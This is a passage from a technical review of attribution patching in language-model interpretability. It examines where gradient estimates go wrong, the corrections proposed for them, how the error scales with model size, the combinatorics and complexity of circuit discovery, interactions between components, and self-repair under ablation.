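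L4H11 had a reliability score of 1.32, well above the threshold. The one-step correction added 0.23 to its estimate, raising it to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th, but the estimate was still off by 0.36. For this head, the higher-order terms seem to matter more than the quadratic term, which Zhang and Wang describe as the dominant part of the error in general. They suggest that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads like this one, whose outputs are large and change a lot when the names are swapped.

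### Is the cause local or further downstream?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from any nonlinearity at the component itself. Their main evidence comes from patching MLP neurons before their activation function. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's second derivative as a correction gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

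The correlation in this comparison could be low even if all the curvature came from the activation function. By the chain rule, the activation function's second derivative affects m only after it is multiplied by the slope of m with respect to the neuron's output. That slope differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, and the local measure that Zhang and Wang describe leaves it out.

Other results in the same paper suggest that much of the error for neurons comes from their own activation function. Patching a neuron just before this function has the same true effect as patching it just after, so any difference between the two estimates must come from the function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches before the function and about 4% for patches after it. Researchers can avoid most of this error by patching neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues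 did for this reason. But an attention head's output has no activation function of its own, so all of the error in its estimate arises downstream.

The argument also leads Zhang and Wang to call AtP* structurally incomplete because, in their account, it uses only local curvature. But AtP*'s query-key fix uses no second derivatives, and its GradDrop step changes the gradient through every later layer. They leave AtP* out of their main table of errors on the grounds that it works at a different granularity. A smaller comparison, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, includes a version they wrote from the published description. This version reduced the error for attention heads by 34%, compared with 77% for the second-order correction. However, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch, which is not the procedure Kramár and colleagues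 proposed, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original AtP* would do.

Downstream curvature might be worse in deeper models, since an early component's output passes through more nonlinear steps. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the curvature changes along each patch. The median estimate was highest for heads in the first layer and fell steadily through to the last layer. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, showed no such trend. Zhang and Wang suggest that its different attention and activation functions spread the nonlinearity more evenly, so architecture may matter as much as the number of layers.

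### Changing how gradients pass backward

Layer normalization downstream of a patch can cause errors in the gradient's estimate of its effect. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed size, so making the whole stream slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the result. Any part of a patch that points along the stream therefore adds nothing to the estimate. For example, if a stream of two numbers changes from (3, 4) to (−3, −4), the rescaled vector reverses direction, but the estimated effect is zero. Nanda gives this as one reason why estimates are poor for the whole residual stream, even close to the output, where he had expected them to be nearly perfect.

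As a remedy, he suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, the factor then stays at 1/5 and the estimate is exact. This works when a patch changes the direction of the stream but not its length, which Kramár and colleagues think is the usual case for large patches. It would fail in a model that uses the length of the stream in its computation. One layer is enough to produce the error if the model has layer normalization. The InterpBench models that come from RASP programs have no layer normalization, so they cannot show the error at any depth.

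In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were also poor for the first MLP layer but good for all the other MLP layers. He thinks the first layer acts as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so the points between two embeddings need not correspond to anything the model ever processes. A linear approximation from one embedding to another may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model responds to the second token.

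Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass through the softmax and the normalization steps to address a kind of self-repair in attention. When a patch reduces the attention weight on one position, the softmax shifts that weight to other positions. If those positions contain the same information, the output barely changes. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation and can make each of the redundant positions look unimportant. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects the compensation.

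Activation patching also lets the softmax compensate, which creates a problem for evaluation: a method that removes the compensation should sometimes disagree with activation patching, even when it works as intended. Zhang and Wang found that GIM reproduced the effects of patching single components less well than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. GIM did better in their 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M, so the result also depends on the setup. They acknowledge that GIM's purpose is to find faithful circuits, not to match single patches.

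Relevance patching (RelP), from 2025, replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients, which divide credit among earlier parts of the network by different rules. Its scores are not Taylor estimates, so the error formula does not apply to them. Zhang and Wang leave RelP out of their comparison for the same reason they leave out AtP*.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

All the corrections so far change how the method computes an estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead measure some of the errors and use them to predict the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the errors having a pattern and doesn't require identifying whether an error comes from saturation, cancellation or curvature.

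On a single prompt, the method works as follows for a layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons:

1. Compute the usual gradient estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick 64 at random, spread evenly over the groups.
3. Measure these 64 with activation patching and take the median of their errors.
4. Measure the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest.
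5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.02, which is close to four of them, while the mean is about 0.12, which is much too large for those four. The choice of which neurons to sample also matters. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings.

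With the representative sample, Guided-AP lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same running time for exact measurements of the largest estimates. A single shift can help because errors within a layer often share a sign. In roughly half of the cases on this model, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer did. Correcting only the largest estimates leaves most of the total error in place. When Zhang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the 256 largest, the total error fell by only 4% to 34%, depending on the task.

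However, the shift does little to help find false negatives. It changes the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by the same amount, so a neuron with a large effect but an estimate near zero still looks like thousands of others. Both Guided-AP and the exact checks already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the shift made the scores more accurate but hardly changed which neurons ranked highest.

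A second version of Guided-AP measures errors on 50 calibration prompts, averages them for each attention head, and adds the result to that head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual recall, this correction cut the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but on IOI it raised the error by 52% in the older model.

Zhang and colleagues think the failure came from how they chose which heads to measure. On each calibration prompt they started with the heads that had the largest estimates, so a head's measured errors came mostly from prompts on which it scored high, and those errors may not be typical. This also limits what the method can discover, because it would never measure a head whose estimate was near zero on every prompt. On factual recall, they measured only 13% to 18% of heads.

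## Whether the gradient error grows with model size

Gradient estimates seem likely to get worse as models get larger and deeper. In *PAHQ*, for example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise gradient-based scoring for its errors in "multi-layer nonlinear computations" and propose a faster version of exact search instead. Zhang and Wang tested this most directly by comparing gradient estimates with activation patching in six models, from GPT-2 small to Google's Gemma-2-9B.

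### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang patched one attention head at a time. For each model and task, they took the five heads with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for those heads, and divided by the range of the true scores. If the true scores range from −0.2 to 1.0 and the five estimates are off by 0.12 on average, the error is 10%. They measured behaviour by the log-probability of the correct next token and used between 35 and 280 prompts for each combination of model and task.

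| Model | Layers | Heads | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 144 | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 384 | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 336 | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 208 | 16.5% | 7.4% (doubtful) | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 672 | – | – | 60.8% |

The relationship between model size and error differs across the three tasks. On IOI, the rank correlation between size and error is −0.1, which is effectively zero. On Greater-Than, the larger models have smaller errors. On factual recall, Pythia-410M has the largest error, but among the other four models, error rises with each increase in size.

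The gradient error depends much more on the task than on model size. The average error is 18% on IOI and 55% on factual recall, and for Llama-3.1-8B alone the error ranges from 19.5% to 53.2%. The IOI errors differ by less than 8 percentage points across models that differ in size by a factor of more than 60.

Some of the difference between tasks may come from the altered prompts. For IOI, Zhang and Wang swapped the names. For the other two tasks, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one, which can turn a sentence into nonsense. Models also split words into tokens differently, so position 3 can fall on different parts of the same sentence.

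The choice of replacement value affects the error even when the model and task stay the same. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the median error over all heads was 4.9% when the replacement values came from another prompt and 13.2% when they were zeros. In Pythia-410M, the median was 13.3% with values from another prompt and 9.4% with zeros.

The Greater-Than results need care, partly because it is unclear which token was replaced. In the standard prompt, position 3 comes before the year, so replacing the token there would not isolate the components that compare years. According to a note to the results, however, the altered token is the two-digit number. The note adds that the task is incompatible with Gemma, whose tokenizer splits such numbers into separate tokens, yet the results include a 7.4% error for that model. Without this figure, the evidence that the error falls with model size comes from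 only three models.

The top five heads are also a smaller share of the larger model, 0.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 3.5% in GPT-2 small, so the measure covers a more extreme group there. If a gradient estimate misses the thirtieth most important head, the measure will not detect this in either model.

### How much of the error a better approximation removes

Smaller steps should reduce any error that comes from curvature, and on IOI they mostly do. Zhang and Wang's five-step second-order correction reduced the error to less than 7% in every model except Pythia-410M, including 3.0% in GPT-2 small and 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual recall, most of the error remained.

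| Factual recall error | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The table uses the version of integrated gradients that follows one head at a time, which Zhang and Wang treat as the limit of achievable accuracy. With ten steps, it still left errors of 32% to 64%, almost the same as the five-step correction. In Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five lowered the error by only 0.04 points, although it lowers the theoretical bound on the remaining error by a factor of 25. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of integrated gradients steps from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3%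 to 18.5%.

Either these models respond too sharply for a few dozen steps to approximate accurately, or the exact and estimated scores measure slightly different things. The published figures don't show which, so for now the factual recall errors are weak evidence about linear approximation in particular.

### Comparing models from the same family

Comparing two sizes of the same model family removes many of these differences. The clearest growth in the first table is from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, where the error on factual recall rises from 51.7% to 60.8%. But the five-step correction removes 11 points of error in the smaller model and only 4 in the larger one. All of the increase is therefore in the error that remains after correction, which may not be due to the gradient.

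The second comparison uses MLP neurons in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. For patches just before the activation function, the median error was 35.2% in the smaller model and 35.4% in the larger one. For patches just after the activation function, where any error must come from later parts of the network, the median rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 3.7–4.9% and 5.4–7.0%, do not overlap.

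This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the error grows with size, because the model family, the type of component and the source of the error are all the same. The growth is slow, since the larger model has almost seven times as many parameters but 1.4 times the error. Two models are too few to establish that the error keeps growing at this rate, but if it did, a model with 28 billion parameters would have a median error of about 10%, still much smaller than the difference between patching a neuron before its activation function and after.

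The one-step correction shows a more consistent pattern, helping less in the larger model of each pair. It removed 17% of the error in Gemma-2-2B and 6% in Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, it removed 67% and 56% for neurons patched before the activation function, and 7% and 2% for neurons patched after it. Even if the gradient's error hardly grows with model size, a larger share of it may be error that a second-order correction cannot remove.

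### Errors in the ranking

The order of the scores can matter more than their values for finding a circuit. Zhang and Wang measured agreement between the estimated and true rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On IOI, τ was 0.57 in GPT-2 small (about 78% of pairs in the right order), 0.35 in Pythia-410M (about 68%), 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B (about 83%) and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 70%).

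Agreement does not track parameter count, but it is lowest in the two models with the most heads. This may be because most heads have almost no effect on the task, so their true order is close to arbitrary. A model with more such heads would then have a lower τ even if the estimates for the important heads were just as good.

The results for the top-ranked heads give some support to the view that the error does not grow with model size. The gradient found 88% of the true top ten heads in Gemma-2-2B and 86% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 93% in GPT-2 small and 70% in Pythia-410M. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest share for the top five, at 78%, but the other three models were only 4 to 10 points higher.

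### More layers, but smaller patches

The argument that the error should grow with depth has some mathematical support. A change in one layer's output alters the input to the next, so the curvatures of successive layers combine, and each layer can enlarge the change it receives. If every layer enlarged a change by 5%, the change would grow 1.8-fold over 12 layers and 4.8-fold over 32. Zhang and Wang cite earlier work showing that bounds on curvature can multiply with depth in this way, so they do not offer a bound for networks of any depth. However, the actual error can stay the same even when the bound grows.

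In a test that replaced one landmark in a prompt with another, their correction removed 59% of the error in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and 54% in GPT-2 small, which has 12. They suggest this is because the deeper model has more interactions between layers for the correction to capture. But the difference is small, the models come from different families, and the average uncorrected error was lower in Pythia-410M (0.0027, compared with 0.0034 in GPT-2 small).

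The error could instead shrink as models grow. Nanda observed that gradient estimates work well for small patches and badly for large ones. Because of layer normalization, "small" here means small relative to the residual stream. A larger model has more components writing to the stream, so each one's share should be smaller.

A rough calculation shows how the smaller patches and greater depth of a larger model could have offsetting effects on the gradient's error. Suppose that the residual stream is the sum of n equally large, unrelated contributions, one from each component. Each contribution's length is then 1/√n of the stream's, which is 8% for the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small and 3% for the 1,056 of Llama-3.1-8B. The gradient's estimate is proportional to the size of the patch and the quadratic error to its square, so at equal curvature the relative error would be 2.6 times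 smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. That model also has 2.7 times as many layers, and if curvature grew in proportion to depth, it would cancel almost exactly this reduction.

Real contributions are far from equal, and the heads that matter for a task tend to be those whose outputs change most. The available measurements also do not show smaller patches in larger models. The median patch in Zhang and Wang's test was 0.73 units long in GPT-2 small and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B, while the curvature changed about seven times more slowly along the patch in Gemma-2-2B. These lengths depend on the scale of each model's activations, so they do not measure a patch's share of the stream. The two models still had similar relative errors on IOI.

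Nanda did not test his rule across model sizes. His experiments used the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and he calls his list of where the method should work "wild speculations, with some limited empirical backing". He expects estimates to be poor in the early layers of a circuit in which many layers build on one another, and good towards the end of a circuit. This prediction is about the depth of the circuit, which can differ from the depth of the model. A 32-layer model may do a simple task in three steps, and a six-layer testbed could be trained to use all six layers.

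### An exact search compared with gradient scores

*PAHQ* gives the most striking figures suggesting that the error grows with model size. Its method speeds up ACDC, the algorithm that tries removing each edge in turn, by doing most of the calculation at lower precision. Reducing everything to 8 bits fails because the smallest change that 8-bit numbers can represent is larger than many of the effects ACDC has to detect. PAHQ therefore keeps 32-bit precision for the attention head whose outgoing edge it is testing, and uses 8 bits for the other heads and 16 for the rest of the model. On GPT-2 small, this cut the running time from 99 minutes to 21.

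Wang, Yang and colleagues then ran PAHQ and edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to score edges, on three larger GPT-2 models. They compared the results by KL divergence, where lower is better.

| KL divergence on IOI | PAHQ | Edge attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.85 | 3.20 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.93 | 3.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.88 | 3.92 |

PAHQ stays roughly level while the gradient method gets 22% worse from medium to XL. All three models come from one family and do the same task, which makes this a better comparison than most. But a circuit's divergence also depends on how many edges it keeps, and Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report the circuits' sizes. They give one threshold, 0.01, for the experiment, with no separate one for the gradient method.

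The comparison would be unfair even with a shared threshold, because ACDC tests each edge after removing others, while edge attribution patching scores every edge in the intact model. The effect ACDC measures for an edge can therefore grow as the circuit shrinks. If 1,000 edges each change the output by 0.005, a method that scores them separately and applies a threshold of 0.01 will drop all of them, even if every score is exact. If the effects add up, the total change is 5, more than any divergence in the table. Larger models have more edges, so the total change from dropping small-effect edges could rise with size even if the gradient stays equally accurate.

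Most of the gap is already present in the smallest of the three models, and the comparison has no result for edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small. IOI is also an unfavourable task for edge attribution patching. In the paper's main tests on smaller models, the method was much worse than PAHQ at recovering the IOI circuit, but slightly better on Greater-Than when both used the logit difference. A fair test of whether the error grows with model size would fix the number of edges, use several tasks and include GPT-2 small.

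### Gradient methods compared with learned scores

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared several gradient methods with a method that learns its scores. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives every component a score, starting at zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick at random how many components to keep.
2. Leave the highest-scoring components mostly intact and move the others towards their values on the altered prompt.
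3. Measure how well the model still does the task.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve the result.

Because the number of components varies from step to step, training gives the scores an order that works for both small and large circuits. Arora and colleagues prove that after the first step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted version of integrated gradients, apart from a small error and a constant shift. Later steps differ because they measure each component while many others are already partly ablated.

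On *MIB*'s 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, the learned scores significantly outperformed every baseline that Arora and colleagues tested. Those baselines included exact patching of single components, so at least part of the advantage must come from choosing components that work well together, and the result is not evidence that gradients misestimate patches. The main results are also averages over the four models, so they cannot show whether the advantage grows with size.

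The comparison is more informative about component types. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned scores did, but ranked MLP layers differently. Exact patching of single components agreed more closely with the learned scores, which suggests that the weaker methods were wrong rather than the learned scores. This fits Zhang and Wang's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the median gradient error was 5.4% for attention heads and 45.6% for whole MLP layers. Their main comparison across models covers only attention heads, so it would not show an increase in MLP error with model size.

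### What corrections cost at eight billion parameters

Researchers who say a method breaks down in large models sometimes mean that it takes too much compute. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible at eight billion parameters, but they mean the version that runs separately for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task. GPT-2 small needs 1,440 passes, and each takes far less compute, so Llama-3.1-8B needs almost 500 times as much compute in total.

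The version that moves all components together needs ten passes per prompt however many heads there are, so it remains practical in large models. Zhang and Wang's own correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models. It took 2.8 times as long as the plain gradient on Pythia-410M and 2.9 times as long on Pythia-2.8B, so the ratio barely changed with model size.

They say the correction takes little compute because it handles all components in the same two backward passes. But a second-order term computed this way also includes interactions between components, which is why they object to moving all components together. Isolating each head's term would take separate passes for each head.

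For attention heads, exact activation patching is a better comparison than integrated gradients. It needs one forward pass per head, while ten steps of integrated gradients need the equivalent of about 30 forward passes. If the estimate of 25 GPU-days is right, patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B exactly would take about 20 GPU-hours, about as much as the second-order correction. Zhang and Wang had to run this patching anyway to measure the errors.

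Their measurements stop at nine billion parameters, and they describe larger models as an open question. Kramár and colleagues tested models up to Pythia-12B, but they mainly measured how much exact checking a researcher needs to find the most important components. That amount depends on the number of candidates as well as on the accuracy of the estimates, so it could rise with model size even if the gradient were no less accurate.

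Measuring the error in a much larger model is possible but would take a lot of compute. By the same arithmetic, exact patching of all 5,120 heads in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters would take about 36 GPU-days for one task. Patching individual neurons would take much longer, even in a smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, 448 times as many as it has heads, so patching each of them would take about a year on a single GPU.

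## How the number of candidates grows, and what one-at-a-time scoring misses

The number of candidates for a circuit depends heavily on whether a researcher counts heads, neurons, edges, token positions or learned features. The parameter count alone does not determine any of these totals.

### Counting edges

Take a model with L layers of H heads, where each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Its edges fall into three groups:

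- **From earlier layers:** At the start of each layer, the residual stream contains the token embeddings plus the outputs of H heads and one MLP from every earlier layer. Adding up these sources over all the layers gives S = L + (H+1)L(L−1)/2. Each source can feed any of the layer's 3H head inputs or its MLP, which makes (3H+1)S edges.
- **Within a layer:** The MLP reads the stream after the heads in its own layer have written to it. This adds HL edges.
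- **To the output:** Every head, every MLP and the embeddings feed the logits directly. This adds L(H+1) + 1 edges.

The total is therefore

edges = (3H+1)S + HL + L(H+1) + 1

For the smallest testbed, with 2 layers of 4 heads, S is 2 + 5 × 1 = 7 and the total is 13 × 7 + 8 + 10 + 1 = 110. For GPT-2 small, S is 870 and the total is 37 × 870 + 144 + 156 + 1 = 32,491. The formula also gives the 386,713 edges that *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the formula's results for other models.

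| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest testbed | – | 2 × 4 | 8 | 110 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 12 × 12 | 144 | 32,491 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 26 × 8 | 208 | 74,218 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 16 × 32 | 512 | 386,713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1,592,881 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 × 25 | 1,200 | 2,235,025 |
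| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 39,667,961 |

In the language models, the number of edges is roughly 1.5 times the square of the total number of heads. GPT-2 XL has less than a fifth of Llama-3-8B's parameters but 40% more edges, because it has more heads. Much of Llama's extra size comes from wider layers, which add no edges. Gemma-2-2B has over 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but only about twice as many edges.

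The count also depends partly on convention. Llama-3-8B shares each key and value among four heads, and counting each shared input only once would reduce its total to 805,681.

More candidates make a ranking harder to use even if the method is just as accurate. Suppose 1% of the edges outside the true circuit score higher than a typical true edge. That would be two or three false edges in the median testbed, which has 262 edges, and about 16,000 in Llama-3-8B, far more than most researchers would want in a circuit. The AUROC would be about the same in both models.

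### Token positions, neurons and learned features

Each edge in these totals covers every token position at once. Finding out where in the prompt a component matters requires scoring each position separately, which multiplies the number of candidates by the length of the prompt. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so on a 15-token prompt, about the length of an IOI sentence, it has about 550,000 combinations of neuron and position. Kramár and colleagues report 2.7 billion for DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The larger model has about 70 times as many neurons and the longer prompt has about 70 times as many tokens, so model size and prompt length contribute about equally to the increase.

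Learned features can add even more candidates. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, but most are inactive on any given token. A feature that is inactive on both the clean and the altered prompt doesn't change, so it doesn't need to be tested.

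Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons. Testing those features instead of the neurons reduces the number of candidates 20- to 50-fold. In 2024 they considered it an open question whether features in the largest models could be this sparse and still reproduce the activations well.

### Single tests and combinations

Each new candidate adds one single test but doubles the number of possible circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching every head separately would take about 20 GPU-hours for one task, by the estimate in the previous section. Patching all 523,776 pairs would take about 14 months on a single GPU.

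Exhaustive search becomes impossible long before models reach this size. A researcher could easily try all 1,024 subsets of the ten components (heads and MLPs) in the smallest testbed, but its 110 edges have about 10³³ subsets, which is too many to test.

A better algorithm might not need to try every candidate. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this possibility for multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. In one version of the problem, the algorithm receives a network, an input and a number u. It must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that none exists.

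They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. A version based on activation patching is also NP-complete. If the circuit must work on every possible input, not just one, the original version falls in a class that researchers believe is harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. It also remains hard if a slightly larger circuit is acceptable, since no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

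These are worst-case results, so they show that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that GPT-2 XL is one of them. Training could produce networks whose structure makes circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Because transformers contain MLPs, the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models. But the results mainly concern finding small circuits, and researchers who accept larger ones can use much faster methods.

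Adolfi and colleagues identify one such easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. A simple way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Removing that neuron again would break the circuit, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. They argue that ACDC, which also removes one part at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits. This would help explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and why its performance varies so much between tasks and settings.

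### Screening first, then checking

Researchers can avoid testing every candidate by using activation patching to confirm only those with the highest gradient estimates. The number of tests required depends on the rank of the lowest-ranked component they need to find. In GPT-2 small, the gradient ranked L4H11 27th of 144 heads, so patching the top 27 would have found it. A neuron at the same relative position in Llama-3.1-8B would rank about 86,000th. For Pythia-12B, though, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* ranked only a small minority of the important components too low.

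Because screening can miss components, Kramár and colleagues also devised a way to put an upper limit on the effect of any component that it missed:

1. Set aside the candidates with the highest estimates, such as the top 1,024.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, including each candidate with probability p, and patch the whole subset at once. Repeat this many times.
3. For each candidate, take the average effect of the runs that included it and subtract the average effect of the runs that did not. If effects simply add up, the contributions of the other candidates cancel on average, and the difference estimates this candidate's own effect.
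4. Find the smallest effect size that the data can rule out, at the chosen level of confidence, for every candidate in the remainder.

This takes fewer runs than testing each candidate separately because every run provides information about all of them. Suppose 10,000 candidates remain, each with a true effect of 0.001. Testing them separately would take 10,000 runs. If effects add up, the standard error of each estimate after 1,000 runs of this method is √(10,000 × 0.001² / 1,000), or about 0.003. By chance alone, the largest of the 10,000 estimates will be about four standard errors from zero, and 99% confidence requires a little over two more, so the upper limit is about 0.02. That is 20 times the true effects but low enough to rule out another effect as large as L4H11's, which was 0.765.

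The number of runs depends on both the number of remaining candidates and their combined strength. If a larger model had 100 times as many candidates, each equally strong, the same limit would take roughly 100 times as many runs as in the smaller model. But if the same total effect were spread over 100 times as many candidates, it would take roughly one hundredth as many runs as in the smaller model. More candidates therefore don't necessarily make the check impractical.

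In one of Kramár and colleagues' two examples, the limit approached the effect of the largest missed component fairly early. In the other, there was no large missed component, and the limit kept falling as they added runs.

### Interactions between components

The limit applies to components that have an effect when patched alone. Suppose heads A and B both copy the correct name and, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, the later layers need only one copy. Patching either head alone doesn't change the logit difference, but patching both lowers it by 2. The interaction between two components is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects, which here is −2 − 0 − 0 = −2. Scoring the heads one at a time gives both a zero, even with exact measurements. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this type of redundancy hides components from methods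 that put altered values into a clean run.

The random-subset check can detect such a pair by accident. Patching A has an effect only in runs that also patch B, so its estimated effect is −2p, or −0.2 if p is 0.1 and −1 if p is 0.5. This estimate is wrong for A alone, but it shows that A matters. But if B was set aside in the first step, no run patches it, and A's estimated effect stays at zero.

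Wu and Barez point out that the effects of edges are not additive either. This is one motivation for methods that score all components together, such as the learned scores in *Matryoshka Attribution*. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It mixes random noise into every component's output and learns how much to add to each. Training increases the noise while keeping the model's output close to the original, and the components with the least noise form the circuit. This takes interactions into account, but it would probably still leave out one of the two name-copying heads, because the model needs only one of them and the training objective favours adding noise to the other.

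Finding both heads requires a test that removes one before measuring the other. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes such a method, by Gong and colleagues, which removes a primary set of components and measures how much more ablating other components then matters. For a short list of candidates, a researcher could test every combination. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination from a given list is practical when the list is short, even in a large network. The number of combinations grows from 1,024 for ten candidates to over a billion for 30.

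### Self-repair

In the example with A and B, both heads copy the name all the time. In self-repair, later components partly compensate for an ablation by changing what they do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the effect of ablating the layer.

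Ablation had the smaller effect for most prompts and layers, although they expected it to have the larger one because it can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training, so dropout can't explain the repair.

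Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when ablating single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to seven billion parameters. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

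Part of the repair comes from the final layer normalization and doesn't require any other component to respond. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, so normalization scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale rises by 2%. The rest of the stream then contributes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Setting a head's output to zero can exaggerate the effect because it tends to shorten the stream more than replacing the output with a value from another input does.

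Another part of self-repair comes from the near-cancellation that also misleads gradient estimates. If a later neuron normally counteracts a head, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to repairing one late head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Attention heads can do the same. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced 39% of the self-repair on IOI to two heads that normally lower the logits of names the model is about to predict. The backup heads work differently, by copying the name themselves.

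Incomplete repair may do little harm to the circuit a method finds. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these can lose a large fraction of their measured effect and still rank near the top. The errors would mostly affect borderline components. Comparing a component's direct effect with its patching effect can reveal repair, and direct effects take little compute to calculate for all components. But as Kramár and colleagues note, components that only pass information to later parts of the circuit have no direct effect, so this comparison cannot reveal repair of their contributions.

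### Whether self-repair grows with model size

If larger models had more backups, self-repair would hide more of their important components. Rushing and Nanda show that self-repair occurs at many model sizes but don't report a trend, and McGrath and colleagues studied only one model. The best evidence comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on IOI. The comparison is unusually clean because all six models were trained on the same data in the same order.

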